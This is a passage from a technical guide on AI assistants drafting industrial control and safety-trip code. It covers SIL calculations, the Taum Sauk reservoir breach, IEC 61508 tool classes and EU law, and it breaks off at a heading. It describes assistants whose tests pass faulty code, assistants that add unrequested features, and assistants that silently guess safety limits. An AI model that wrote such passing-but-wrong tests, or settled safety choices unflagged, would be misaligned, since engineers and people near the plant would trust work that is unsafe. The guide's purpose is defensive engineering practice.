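| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

These bands apply to functions that act rarely, such as a backup trip. The petrol tank's trip, at 5 × 10⁻³, needs SIL 2. The figure covers the whole chain of switch, controller, program and valve, so no piece of code is SIL 2 by itself. If the owners build the trip without following IEC 61511, they can claim at most a tenfold reduction in overfills under the British guidance. That would leave one overfill in 1,000 years, 20 times the tolerable rate.

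The same analysis sorts the requests that an engineer might make to an assistant:

| Request | If the result is wrong | What could still prevent an overflow |
|---|---|---|
| A delivery report that only reads data | The total is wrong | Everything works as before |
| The filling control | The tank needs its alarm and trip more often | Alarm and trip |
| The alarm | The operator gets no warning | Trip |
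| The trip | The tank overflows when control and alarm have both failed | Nothing |

The trip deserves the most caution, but the filling control also carries risk. If a new version failed 0.5 times a year instead of 0.1, the tank would overflow at five times the tolerable rate, even if the trip were unchanged.

### Random and systematic faults

Hardware fails at unpredictable times. A float sticks or a relay contact welds shut, and nobody knows until the next test. If a part fails dangerously λ times a year and someone tests it every T years, a failure goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, so the part's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is roughly λT/2. A switch that fails once in 100 years and is tested yearly has a PFD of 0.01 × 1 / 2, or 5 × 10⁻³. That would use up the trip's whole allowance, but testing the switch twice a year would halve its PFD.

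A systematic fault, such as the overwritten trip in the first section, comes from the design or the program and recurs whenever the same conditions do. It does not develop with age, and an identical spare controller running the same program has the same fault.

Suppose the trip's hardware exactly meets its target, but there is a 1% chance that the logic is wrong and never acts:

```
PFD           = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.01495
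overfill rate = 0.01 × 0.01495 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ a year
```

That is three times the tolerable rate. Even perfect hardware would leave 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ a year, which is still twice the limit. These rates are also averages. Of 100 such tanks, 99 would meet the limit, and the other would overflow 200 times as often as the limit allows. Its owner would probably not discover the fault until the trip was needed.

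The calculation shows how little room there is for a programming error, but the standards do not let an engineer simply enter a 1% chance that the program is wrong. Nobody could measure that chance. Switch failure rates come from many similar switches in service, while a trip program may exist in a single copy. The engineer cannot use the benchmark error rates in the previous section instead, because they describe small exercises before any review. The program is also already either right or wrong, so the 1% describes the engineer's uncertainty, which more checking can change.

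The standards therefore manage systematic faults through working practices: a clear specification, reviews, tests and control of changes, with more rigour at higher SILs. The limit on claims for ordinary control has a similar basis. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* explains that small changes to ordinary control software may not get the scrutiny that changes to a safety system would. A good record is then weak evidence of how the program will behave after its latest change. Assistants make small changes quicker and easier, which strengthens the case for the limit.

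### When one cause defeats several layers

The tank program in the first section put the trip in the same controller as the filling control. That trip would earn no credit here, however good its logic. When the initiating event is a failure of the ordinary control system, the British guidance allows that system to be counted only once more in the calculation, as either a control function or an alarm. The engineer must also show that the two functions are sufficiently independent, with separate sensors and valves. In this example, the alarm has already taken that credit.

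| Arrangement | Overfills a year | Compared with the tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent alarm and separate SIL 2 trip | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | equal |
| Trip in the filling controller | 0.01 | 200 times |
| Trip in the filling controller, alarm on the failed gauge | 0.1 | 2,000 times |

In a common cause failure, one event disables several safeguards. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023), a notice from Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes a case in a unit that recovers petrol vapour displaced when tankers and ships fill. When the unit's ordinary control system failed, the valves to and from a storage tank stayed open, and liquid flowed through the unit and out of its air stack. The overfill protection relied on the same control system and failed with it. The overheating protection and emergency shutdown also relied on that system. HSE told operators to physically examine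 their own units and compare them with the drawings and hazard studies.

Separate hardware does not protect against a shared misunderstanding. Suppose the trip has its own transmitter and controller, and the same assistant writes the filling control, the trip and the tests. Both controllers receive the level as a whole number, with 27,648 meaning a full tank, but the assistant assumes full is 32,767, the largest value a 16-bit signed integer can hold.

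A full tank now reads as 84%. Filling is supposed to stop at 80% but continues until the tank is really 95% full. The trip is set to act at a reading of 95%, which the tank can never reach. The assistant's test for the trip feeds in 31,129, which it takes to be 95%, and the valve closes as expected. All the tests pass, although no tank level could produce that number. Comparing one reading with a known level in the real tank would expose the error.

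Studies of general software suggest this is a problem with assistants. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that five models had written for Python tasks, leaving out those with the most obvious faults. The models' tests detected about 14% of the faults when written after the faulty code, and 25% when written from the task description before any code. Asking the model to reason step by step appeared to make no difference. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only 2.98% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code failed on that code and passed on the corrected version.

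Writing the tests first therefore helps, but in the first of these studies it still missed three quarters of the faults. Another option is to have a different assistant write the trip. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats a 1986 experiment to test how independent such programs are. In the original, 27 students separately wrote the same missile-defence program, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. This time AI coding agents wrote the programs, using 23 models and three programming languages. The 48 programs that passed a 200-case entrance test then ran on a million random inputs.

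Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Taking a majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but it would have cut it to below one if the failures had been independent. A second assistant is therefore worth having, but it can't count as an independent layer of protection while it works from the same ambiguous description.

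### How much testing can support

An engineer might hope to settle the matter by testing the trip until its PFD is beyond doubt. If the true PFD were exactly 5 × 10⁻³, the trip would work each time with probability 0.995, and would pass n tests in a row with probability 0.995ⁿ. To support a lower PFD at 95% confidence, n must be large enough that a trip this bad would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test:

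```
0.995ⁿ ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 ≈ 597.6
```

The trip must therefore meet 598 demands without a failure. For a PFD below 10⁻³, where SIL 3 begins, it must meet 2,995. Normal operation will never produce that many demands, because the trip on this tank is needed only about once a century.

A simulator can run 598 tests in minutes, but they count only if they represent the demands that the real tank would place on the trip. The obvious test from the first section, raising the level with a working transmitter, would pass all 598 times on the faulty program because it never makes the tank depend on its trip. Simulated tests of the program also don't show whether the real valve will close.

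However, a trip that never acts would fail the first test that required it to act, so one well-chosen test can rule out the 1% case above. The hundreds of tests are needed for faults that appear on only some demands, such as a trip that works except after a power cut.

### The backup at Taum Sauk

The Taum Sauk reservoir, which overflowed in 2005, relied on automatic control, operators and a backup trip to prevent overfilling. The operators used the same loose level sensors as the automatic control, so they were not an independent layer of protection. The only other layer was the backup trip, which used two probes near the rim.

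The official investigations confirm two separate faults in this backup. One was the height of the probes:

| Point | Feet above sea level |
|---|---|
| Lowest panel of the wall | 1,596.99 |
| Lower probe | 1,597.4 |
| Upper probe | 1,597.66 |
| Highest water level, as FERC estimated it | 1,597.6 to 1,597.8 |

Hendron and colleagues counted 33 wall panels lower than the upper probe. In November 2004 the probes had hung at 1,596.0 and 1,596.2 feet, below every panel. Someone later raised the probes, apparently to prevent false trips, but Hendron and colleagues found no record of exactly when or why. According to FERC, comments in the controller programs gave the probe heights as 1,596.5 and 1,596.7 feet. An engineer or assistant who read only the code would have concluded that both probes were below the top of the wall.

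The other fault was the later requirement that both probes be wet before the backup would stop the pumps. Suppose each probe fails to respond 1 time in 100, independently of the other. If either probe can stop the pumps, the backup fails 1 time in 10,000. If both must respond, it fails about 1 time in 50, or 200 times as often. In a program, writing `AND` instead of `OR` can be enough to cause this difference. Neither probe was defective on the night of the breach, and both worked when investigators tested them.

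Warnings preceded the breach. On 27 September, staff found the water within four inches of the top of the wall. An internal email of 7 October noted that the lower probe should have responded if the water had been that high. But the system gave no alarm and made no log entry when only the lower probe was wet, so staff could not tell from the logs whether it had responded. On the evening before the breach, the displayed level took 20 minutes to rise one foot with both pumps running, instead of the usual 7 or 8 minutes. FERC notes that the system recorded these readings but had no alarm for an abnormal rate of rise.

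The breach released more than a billion gallons of water and injured a family of five, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2006). The owner, AmerenUE, agreed to pay $15 million without admitting or denying the alleged violations. Seven of these concerned unsound engineering or operation, and four of those were software changes: a correction to the level reading, the 60-second delay, the requirement for both probes, and an alarm that only the upper probe could set off. Under the settlement, a new chief dam safety engineer must review and approve every change to a dam's control system before it takes effect.

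## What safety standards require of the code and of the tool that wrote it

Functional safety standards require the kind of control that the Taum Sauk settlement imposed, but before anything goes wrong. They set out how a team should specify, write, check and change a program that people's safety depends on, and how far the team may trust its software tools. Committees wrote the current editions with human programmers and tools such as compilers in mind. An AI assistant resembles both, and engineers disagree about which rules should apply to it.

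### Which standard governs which program

The general standard is IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2010). Part 3 covers the software inside a safety system and any software used to develop one, so it applies to an AI assistant that drafts trip logic. Most control engineers work to a narrower standard that adapts IEC 61508 to their industry.

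| Standard | What it governs | How it grades a function | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Safety systems in general, and the devices sold for use in them | SIL 1 to 4 | The built-in software of a safety PLC |
| IEC 61511 | Safety instrumented systems at process plants | SIL 1 to 4 | The petrol tank's trip |
| ISO 13849 | Safety-related controls on machines, including hydraulic and pneumatic ones | Performance level a to e | The guard interlock on a press |
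| IEC 62061 | Safety-related controls on machines | SIL 1 to 3 | The same interlock, if the builder prefers this standard |

The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2023), a guide for assessors, makes the same distinction between a device and its application. The maker of a safety PLC follows IEC 61508 for the software built into it, while the engineer who programs a tank's trip on that PLC follows IEC 61511. A separate series, IEC 62443, covers protection against attackers.

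The tank's ordinary filling control is not a safety function, so none of the four standards governs its code directly. The owner still has to manage changes to the filling control, because the SIL calculation assumes that this control fails dangerously no more than about once in ten years.

### From requirement to validated program

The standards describe a lifecycle, meaning a fixed order of work in which each stage leaves a record for the next one to check against. IEC's draft third edition of Part 3 (2025) keeps the order that engineers already know. For the tank's trip it might look like this:

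| Stage | What the team records |
|---|---|
| Safety requirements | When `HighOK` goes FALSE, shut the inlet valve within 30 seconds and keep it shut until a person resets the trip |
| Validation plan | How someone will show this on the real tank, including with a broken switch wire |
| Design | A separate controller and valve; only one statement writes to the valve |
| Code | The program, under version control |
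| Module and integration tests | Results for each block alone, then for the blocks together |
| Integration with hardware | Results on the actual controller |
| Validation | Evidence that the installed trip meets every safety requirement |
| Modification | Which earlier stages each later change reopens |

The 30 seconds in the first row must come from data about the plant. The 61508 Association defines the process safety time as the interval between a dangerous failure and the resulting accident if the safety function does not act. The trip has only the last part of that interval to act. If 45 cubic metres of space remain above the switch and the pipeline delivers 15 cubic metres a minute, the valve has three minutes to close fully. An assistant cannot work out this figure from the program alone.

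The team writes the validation plan before the code so that the code cannot influence the plan. An engineer working only from the requirement has to ask what happens when the switch wire breaks, and testing for this would expose the faulty tank program.

The standards set lighter requirements for languages that limit what a programmer can do. In the most limited kind, the user only sets values, such as the range and alarm levels of a smart pressure transmitter. Ladder and function block diagrams allow more, within limits set by the controller's safety manual. IEC 61511 covers both kinds, but programs in unrestricted languages such as C must meet the heavier requirements of IEC 61508. Structured Text falls between the diagrams and C. Some safety controllers accept a restricted form of it, while others accept only diagrams. The safety controller may therefore not accept the language that best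 suits an AI assistant.

**Traceability.** Each safety requirement must be traceable to the code and tests that deal with it, and each piece of code must be traceable to a requirement. Tracing code back to requirements is especially useful with assistants, which sometimes add features that nobody requested. If a draft clears the trip automatically after ten minutes, no requirement will match that line. Tracing a requirement to code does not prove that the program meets it. In the faulty tank program, the line that closes the valve traces to the requirement, but a later line overrides that command.

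The person who assesses the work must be independent of the people who did it, and higher SILs require more independence. According to the 61508 Association, SIL 1 requires an independent person, SIL 2 an independent person or department, SIL 3 an independent department or organisation, and SIL 4 an independent organisation. Where there is a choice, greater complexity or novelty favours the stricter option, and a team's first use of an assistant counts as novel. Because independence is defined in terms of people and their organisations, a second assistant does not provide it, though it may find faults.

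An informal scale in IEC 61508 ranks evidence by its rigour. R1 covers tests that rest on judgement, R2 covers tests or analysis with objective criteria, such as how much of the code the tests exercised, and R3 covers systematic reasoning such as formal proof. The 61508 Association gives R1 as the minimum for SIL 1 and 2, R2 where available for SIL 3, and the highest rigour available for SIL 4.

A team can sometimes rely on the record of existing software instead, but the record has to be very long. In *IEC 61508*, a talk on tool qualification, EL-Sayed (2024), an engineer at the certification company UL Solutions, calculates that supporting a SIL 1 claim with 95% confidence takes about three million hours of running without failure. That is more than 340 years for a single controller, so in practice the hours have to come from many identical copies. New code from an assistant has no running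 hours, even if it closely resembles an old block.

Before changing a safety program, the team works out what the change could affect. After the change, it rechecks the altered block and any others affected, then either reruns old tests or validates the whole system again. An AI assistant asked to lengthen one delay may return the entire program with other lines reworded. Every changed line is then part of the modification, so the engineer must either assess them all or restore the ones that didn't need to change.

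### Tool classes T1, T2 and T3

IEC 61508 also sets requirements for off-line support tools, which engineers use away from the running plant. It classifies them by how an error in the tool could affect the safety program. The third column below gives EL-Sayed's examples. The fourth column applies the definitions to an AI assistant, which the 2010 edition does not do.

| Class | What a mistake in the tool can do | Example | Comparable task for an assistant |
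|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Nothing that contributes to the executable program | Text editor | Tidying the wording of a manual |
| T2 | Fail to reveal a fault, but not create one | Static analysis tool, which checks code without running it | Reviewing code or writing tests |
| T3 | Put a fault into the executable program | Optimising compiler | Writing code |

A team must justify its choice of tools in every class. For a T3 tool, it also needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. If a T2 or T3 tool generates items kept under version control, the team must record the tool alongside the program. It must also qualify each new version of a tool before relying on it.

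EL-Sayed points out that requirements tools fall into T1, the lowest class, which calls for no analysis of the risk from tool errors, even where those errors could affect safety. AI assistants widen this gap. For example, an assistant might change a reservoir requirement from "either probe stops the pumps" to "both probes". The code, tests and trace could all match the new requirement and still be wrong. An assistant's edits to safety requirements therefore need at least as much scrutiny as its code.

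### Tool or author?

An assistant that writes code fits the definition of T3 because its output contributes to the executable program. On this view, the team must justify the assistant much as it would a compiler. The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, has a comparable scheme, which some companies already apply to AI. Di Miscio and Saracino (2026), in *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, describe an AI reviewer at NVIDIA that they classified as a tool under that standard. The reviewer checks other AI systems' work, and people oversee both.

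The opposing view is that the assistant is an author whose draft the team should verify as it would a colleague's. A team has to trust its compiler because hardly anyone reads machine code, but an engineer can read, test and reject the source code an assistant writes. *Generation and Verification* (2026) takes this approach with an assistant for C and C++ projects at the automotive supplier AUMOVIO. There, AI-written code must trace to a requirement and pass a review and other checks before anyone adds it to the project. In the pilot, developers used the verification function more than any other, often on code they already had, and they did not fully trust the assistant's output despite its good scores. The pilot is better evidence of how engineers want to work than of how many faults the process removes.

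The first obstacle to qualifying an assistant as a T3 tool is that the team has to show that the tool meets its specification. A compiler's specification is the definition of the language it translates. An assistant's specification would have to be something like "writes a correct program from any description", and the benchmarks show that no assistant meets it.

The team could set a lower target and try to show that the assistant gets fewer than 1 block in 100 wrong. By the same calculation as for testing the trip, that takes 299 correct blocks in a row. At the best rate measured on CycleBench, 87.71%, the assistant would produce its first wrong block after about eight attempts on average. Even 299 successes would be evidence only about the tested version on similar tasks. Suppliers of hosted models replace them often, and the team would have to restart the count each time.

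An AI assistant also differs from a compiler because its output is not repeatable. *I still care about the code*, an article on martinfowler.com, argues that language models are not compilers because a compiler's output is repeatable and predictable. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that engineers usually build randomness into these models. The same request may produce a different program the next day, so a successful test of the assistant does not show that the later program is correct.

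Both problems are easier to handle under the author view. Two engineers would not write the same program either, and one engineer might write it differently a week later. The standards handle this variation by requiring the draft to be put under version control, so that every review and test applies to that exact program. Replacing the model does not invalidate the checks on existing code, but it matters for the next draft, because reviewers who have learned where the old model usually makes mistakes may look in the wrong places.

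But the standards expect competent people to do safety work and answer for it, so an assistant does not quite count as an author. The engineer who submits the draft has to take that role and be able to explain every line. That engineer can't also be the independent assessor, even if they typed little of the code. The approach also works only if the team keeps checking everything. A team that reads one in ten of the assistant's blocks is trusting the assistant for the other nine, and would need evidence about the tool that the team cannot get.

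For code drafting, treating the assistant as an author is more workable than treating it as a tool, provided that people verify the whole program without relying on the assistant. If the assistant's verdict replaces a check, as when it is the only reviewer, the team is using it as a tool and should justify it as one. In either case, the team should record the model version and the request so that it can find related drafts if a fault turns up later. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* (2026) describes a draft amendment for railway software that combines the two approaches. Its guidance on AI support tools covers validation of their output, independence of roles, and tracking of tool and model versions.

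Other industries have not settled the question either. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin reported knowing of no provision for model-generated code in the main aviation software standards. Analog Devices' *desirable properties of software*, a company blog post, says IEC 61508 demands systematic evidence that software has the right properties, and asks whether that will still be possible when AI generates the software. It will be possible if people can produce the evidence from the finished code, but evidence about how the author reasoned will be harder to obtain.

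### How the third edition would treat tools

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 offers a way to resolve much of this dispute because it takes account of what happens to a tool's output. A normative annex in Part 3 sets requirements for how much confidence a team needs in an off-line tool. EL-Sayed described the scheme as it stood in November 2024, and the published draft keeps the same structure.

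The team grades three things. One is the tool's impact class, where the top class is for tools that can introduce errors into a safety function. Another is the safety impact, on a scale from 1 to 4. The last is how well the user can detect the tool's errors: at TD1 from the tool's direct input or output, at TD2 only from data derived from them, and at TD3 by neither means. Together they give the required level of confidence in the tool, again from 1 to 4. For a tool that can introduce errors, the levels are:

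| Safety impact | TD1: errors detected on direct output | TD2: errors detected on derived data | TD3: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | None | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Assuming that SIL 2 corresponds to a safety impact of 2, the confidence needed in the assistant for the tank's SIL 2 trip depends on how the team detects errors. Reading and analysing the assistant's source text would presumably count as TD1, which requires no minimum level of confidence. Testing only the compiled program would presumably count as TD2, which requires level 1. That level mainly calls for user documentation and a plan for using the tool. A team that does neither needs level 2, where the draft also highly recommends assessing the tool where it will be used, controlling its configuration, gathering evidence from its usage history and managing known problems.

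At level 3, evidence of how the supplier specified and verified the tool is highly recommended, and level 4 adds evidence of the tool's internal architecture and module testing. The supplier of a language model could hardly provide this evidence, because nobody designed the model's learned behaviour module by module. A team can therefore use an assistant at the higher SILs only if the team has strong checks of its own.

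The scheme also gives teams a reason to overstate those checks. A quick read-through does not qualify for TD1 just because the reviewer is reading the tool's direct output. Tests that a model writes after the code miss most faults, so a team that relies on them can claim little detection.

An assistant that writes safety code does not belong in the lowest impact class, which needs no qualification. That class is for tools whose errors have negligible impact compared with human errors, and the benchmark error rates are too high for that.

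### Where the new texts stand

The new edition of IEC 61508 was close to publication at the start of December 2026, but the 2010 edition remains current until IEC issues the replacement. Voting on Part 1, which sets the general requirements, closed on 13 November 2026, according to the catalogue entry for IEC's third edition of Part 1 (2026). IEC's vote on Part 7, which describes techniques, closed the same day. The committee vote on the draft of Part 3, which covers software, closed on 16 May 2025. A catalogue entry for the European version of IEC's Part 3 (2025) gave a publication date of 14 September 2026 but still listed it as unpublished.

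The draft of Part 3 of the new edition covers AI only by referring to outside guidance, and the edition will have no chapter on the subject. Part 1 adds more detailed requirements on people's competence and on levels of independence, both of which matter to a team that uses an assistant.

One table in the 2010 edition advises against "artificial intelligence – fault correction" from SIL 2 upwards. That entry concerns AI that corrects faults inside a running safety system. Engineers sometimes conclude from it that the edition forbids AI, but the entry doesn't cover an assistant that drafts a fixed program for people to check.

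The main outside guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design and develop safety functions. It notes that some international standards explicitly forbid AI. Because it is a technical report, it provides information and does not set requirements.

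The report, which the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) has adopted unchanged, sorts uses of AI into levels. Levels B1 and B2 cover AI used only during development, such as an off-line support tool. It also classifies AI technology by whether existing standards can be applied to it. Class I technology can follow them fully, and Class II can do so with additional methods. For Class III, no sufficient set of methods was known when the report appeared. A large language model seems closest to Class III, because nobody can specify or inspect most of what it has learned. The fixed program that it drafts is ordinary software, so existing standards apply to it in full. This is another reason to focus on verifying the program instead of certifying the model.

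ISO/IEC TS 22440, a set of technical specifications in three parts, will build on the report. BSI, the British standards body, says the work is needed because existing functional safety standards do not comprehensively address AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project entry for Part 1, describes requirements that extend to using AI "to design, develop and verify safety-related functions". BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance with the same scope, and Part 3 gives examples. The comment period on ISO/IEC's committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. According to BSI, specialists from the AI and functional safety committees are writing the series jointly. The series may eventually settle how to treat an AI assistant, but a team should not claim conformity to a draft.

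### The December 2025 guidance

On 3 December 2025, NSA (2025), CISA and agencies from six other countries released guidance on AI in operational technology. It states that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such environments. The guidance is voluntary.

The line appears in a table of risks, in an entry about whether AI is reliable enough to make critical decisions independently. The entry also warns that operators might act on information a model has invented. An assistant that drafts a program for engineers to verify isn't making such decisions, so the guidance does not rule out code drafting.

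The guidance does apply to choices inside a draft. In the tank program, for example, the trip acts at 95%, a broken wire counts as a high level, and only a person can reset the trip. If an assistant chose any of these and the engineer accepted the draft without noticing, the engineer has left a safety decision to a language model. Following the guidance means that people make such choices in the safety requirements, before asking for code.

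CISA and ASD's ACSC advise engineers to put control logic changes recommended by more passive AI systems through the plant's existing change management. For AI that actively updates logic, they call for points where a person can intervene, because problems can escalate before operators notice. They also tell owners to ask suppliers for control over when AI features are on or off, and for notice if a supplier finds that its AI can give improper advice. These terms are worth putting in the contract for an engineering product with a built-in assistant.

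### What binds in law

Standards become binding mainly through contracts, regulators and legislation. In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It sets essential safety requirements for machines, and manufacturers can use harmonised standards to show that a design meets them. ISO 13849 and IEC 62061 have long served this purpose under the directive.

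The regulation counts software as a safety component if it performs a safety function and is sold separately. Control systems must be designed so that faults in their logic do not lead to hazardous situations, whether a person or an AI assistant wrote that logic. Manufacturers must also make it possible to log the versions of safety software loaded after the machine went on sale or into service, and to keep each record for five years after the upload. Whoever is responsible for a change to a machine already in use can become its legal manufacturer if the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and also requires significant new protective measures. An engineer who uses an assistant to rework a press's safety logic should check whether this applies before starting.

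The regulation requires an outside body to assess machine-learning safety components with fully or partly "self-evolving behaviour". A fixed program does not evolve after installation, so an assistant's help in writing it does not bring it into this category. The petrol tank mostly falls under EU and British rules on major accident hazards, which require the site's operator to take all necessary measures to prevent an accident.

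The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies to AI systems and classifies some safety components as high-risk. An AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and the product needs third-party assessment. It can also be high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, including the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An AI system that monitors water pressure to protect a network could qualify.

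A fixed trip program that an assistant drafted is probably not an AI system. The Act defines such a system by its ability to infer how to produce outputs, and the tank program only compares values. The recitals leave a small doubt, because they exclude systems whose rules were defined by "natural persons" alone, and here a model helped define them. The better reading is that classification depends on how the program behaves when it runs. An assistant also does not become a safety component by drafting code in an office, though an agent that adjusts protective logic on a live water network might well be one.

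The Act originally applied its high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 for the infrastructure category and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, and EU negotiators provisionally agreed to this in May 2026. The negotiations also covered how far the Machinery Regulation, rather than the AI Act, should govern AI in machinery. A machine builder should therefore check the amended Act before planning around any of these dates.

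### What each kind of function permits and demands

No standard or law described above prohibits an assistant from drafting ordinary control code. For safety functions, the middle column of the table is a judgement rather than wording from the standards. It follows from treating the engineer as the author and verifying the whole draft.

| Function | What an assistant may do | What people must do before use |
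|---|---|---|
| Report or display that only reads data | Draft and revise it | Check the figures and confirm that it cannot write to a controller |
| Ordinary control, such as filling | Draft and revise it | Study what wrong outputs could do; review, test and control every change |
| Alarm or trip in the ordinary controller | Draft it from stated limits | All of the above; claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk, and only with sufficient independence |
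| SIL 1 or SIL 2 safety function | Draft it in a language that the safety manual allows, with people choosing the limits, safe state and reset rule | Write safety requirements and a validation plan first; trace both ways; use an independent assessor; validate the installed function |
| SIL 3 safety function | Draft it only where strong checks would detect its errors without its help | All of the above, with objective test criteria where available and an independent department or organisation |
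| SIL 4 safety function | Help with background work; drafting the code is hard to justify | Use the highest rigour available, such as formal proof, and an independent organisation |
| Machine safety function | The same as for the corresponding SIL | Follow ISO 13849 or IEC 62061; from 20 January 2027, meet the Machinery Regulation for new machines sold in the EU |
| Safety decision on a running plant, such as bypassing a trip | Supply information for a person to check | Have an authorised person decide, through the plant's change procedure |

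## What the assistant should ask, state and decline

An assistant may draft a trip if people choose its limits, safe state and reset rule. Requests are often short and leave out some of these choices. The assistant can fill the gaps with plausible guesses, which makes the draft look finished. People remain in control of these choices only if the assistant notices the gaps, asks about the dangerous ones and marks its guesses.

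### Three kinds of uncertainty

An assistant working on the tank program can be unsure about the request, about its own code or about the plant.

| Uncertainty | Tank example | Who can settle it | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact missing from the request | Does a broken switch wire read as high level? | The engineer, in a sentence | Ask |
| Doubt about the code | Can `Reset` clear a trip while the level is still high? | A compiler, a test or a reviewer | Run the check, or name the doubtful line |
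| The condition of the plant | Does the valve really shut? | Someone standing at the tank | List it as a test still to run |

Asking the wrong party can produce a confident wrong answer. A model can't find out how an electrician wired a switch by rereading its own code. An engineer at a desk can't always answer questions about the plant either, as the wrong probe heights in the Taum Sauk programs showed.

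For a program that moves equipment, six questions cover most of the dangerous gaps:

| Question | What a wrong guess could do to the tank |
|---|---|
| Which position is safe when the output is off or the power fails? | The valve stays open in a power cut, whatever the program commands |
| What does the switch input read at high level, and what does it read with a broken wire? | A broken wire disables the trip and nobody notices |
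| What are the units and range of each measurement? | If `Level` runs from 0 to 1, it is always below 80, so filling never stops by itself |
| Which condition wins when two conflict? | `Reset` clears the trip while the liquid is still too high |
| What should happen after a power cut, and after a reset? | Filling restarts with nobody watching |
| Does anyone rely on this logic to prevent injury? | A safety function ends up in the ordinary controller |

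The assistant should ask a question when two plausible answers would lead to different programs and one of those programs could hurt someone. Most gaps in a request don't need a question, and asking about all of them would be tiresome. The assistant can choose a variable name or the width of a dead band itself and state what it chose.

If the engineer doesn't yet know a safety limit, the assistant can write a name such as `HIGH_TRIP_LIMIT` and leave it undeclared. The program then won't compile until a person supplies the number. If the assistant instead guessed a plausible value such as 95.0, the program would compile, and the guess might stay in it for years.

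### The same command in two machine states

A recent test of commands to running machines shows how much a missing fact limits a model. Suppose an operator types "set machine speed to 100 RPM" into a chat window connected to a PLC. The change is acceptable if the machine's light curtain, a beam that detects someone reaching in, is clear, but dangerous if someone has just interrupted the beam. The model cannot tell which is true from the command alone.

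*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) describes an answerability audit, which records whether a model receives the information that the right answer depends on. The audit then pairs one command with two machine states that need opposite answers, and counts a pair as correct only if the model gets both right. The 15 pairs came from a filling station, a mixing tank and a machine with a safety door, and in 12 of them only one value differs between the states. In one pair, the command is to open the inlet valve, and the tank is at 50% in one state and 96% in the other.

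Four small open models had to allow or deny each command. The first input contained only the command, the second added the equipment's rules, and the third also added the current values. Each model answered five times, and the most frequent answer counted.

| Model | Command only | With rules | With rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
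| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The three successes without state were luck. In each, the model gave different answers to identical prompts, and the majority answer happened to be correct.

A short proof shows that no model could do better than luck in the first two columns. Take a command whose correct answer is "allow" in one state and "deny" in the other. A model that sees only the text receives the same input twice. If it always gives the same answer to the same input, it is right once and wrong once. If it answers at random and says "allow" with probability q, it is right in the first state with probability q and in the second with probability 1 − q:

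```
expected correct answers per pair = q + (1 − q) = 1
```

The result doesn't depend on the model's size or skill. Adding the rules doesn't help either, because they are also the same in both states.

An ordinary accuracy score can hide a model's inability to tell safe cases from unsafe ones. Of the 50 cases in the test, 33 were unsafe. Given only the command, Mistral Small denied everything and scored 66%, while Mistral 7B allowed everything and scored 34%. A test with mostly safe cases would have reversed their ranking.

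Taukoor and colleagues also swapped the two states within each pair, which reversed the correct answers. Mistral Small followed the change in 14 pairs and Qwen in 11, which shows that their answers depended on the values and not just on the presence of extra text. Llama denied nearly everything even when it had all the facts, so supplying the information makes a right answer possible but does not guarantee one.

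The scores are weak evidence of how other models would perform. The researchers wrote the commands and most of the rules, and chose pairs in which state decides the answer, so the test does not measure how often state decides the answer in a real plant. The state values were complete, current and clearly named, which plant data often isn't. Nobody ran the commands on a machine or a simulator. Today's strongest models would probably score higher if given the state, but the proof applies to them too.

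The test also gave the model no way to defer. When Qwen had the rules but not the machine's state, 37 of its 50 cases ended without a clear "allow" or "deny", and some replies mentioned missing machine values. Taukoor and colleagues don't count these cases as deliberate deferrals, because formatting errors or disagreement between repeats could also explain them. They recommend that a real interface let the model defer, and that a separate check read trusted machine state and apply the rules before anything moves.

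The same argument applies to drafting. Two plants might send the same request, "close the valve when the high-level switch operates", but if the switch input goes FALSE at high level in one plant and TRUE in the other, no single program is right for both. Unlike the models in the test, an assistant drafting a program can ask which way the switch works, and a short answer resolves the ambiguity.

### Whether models ask

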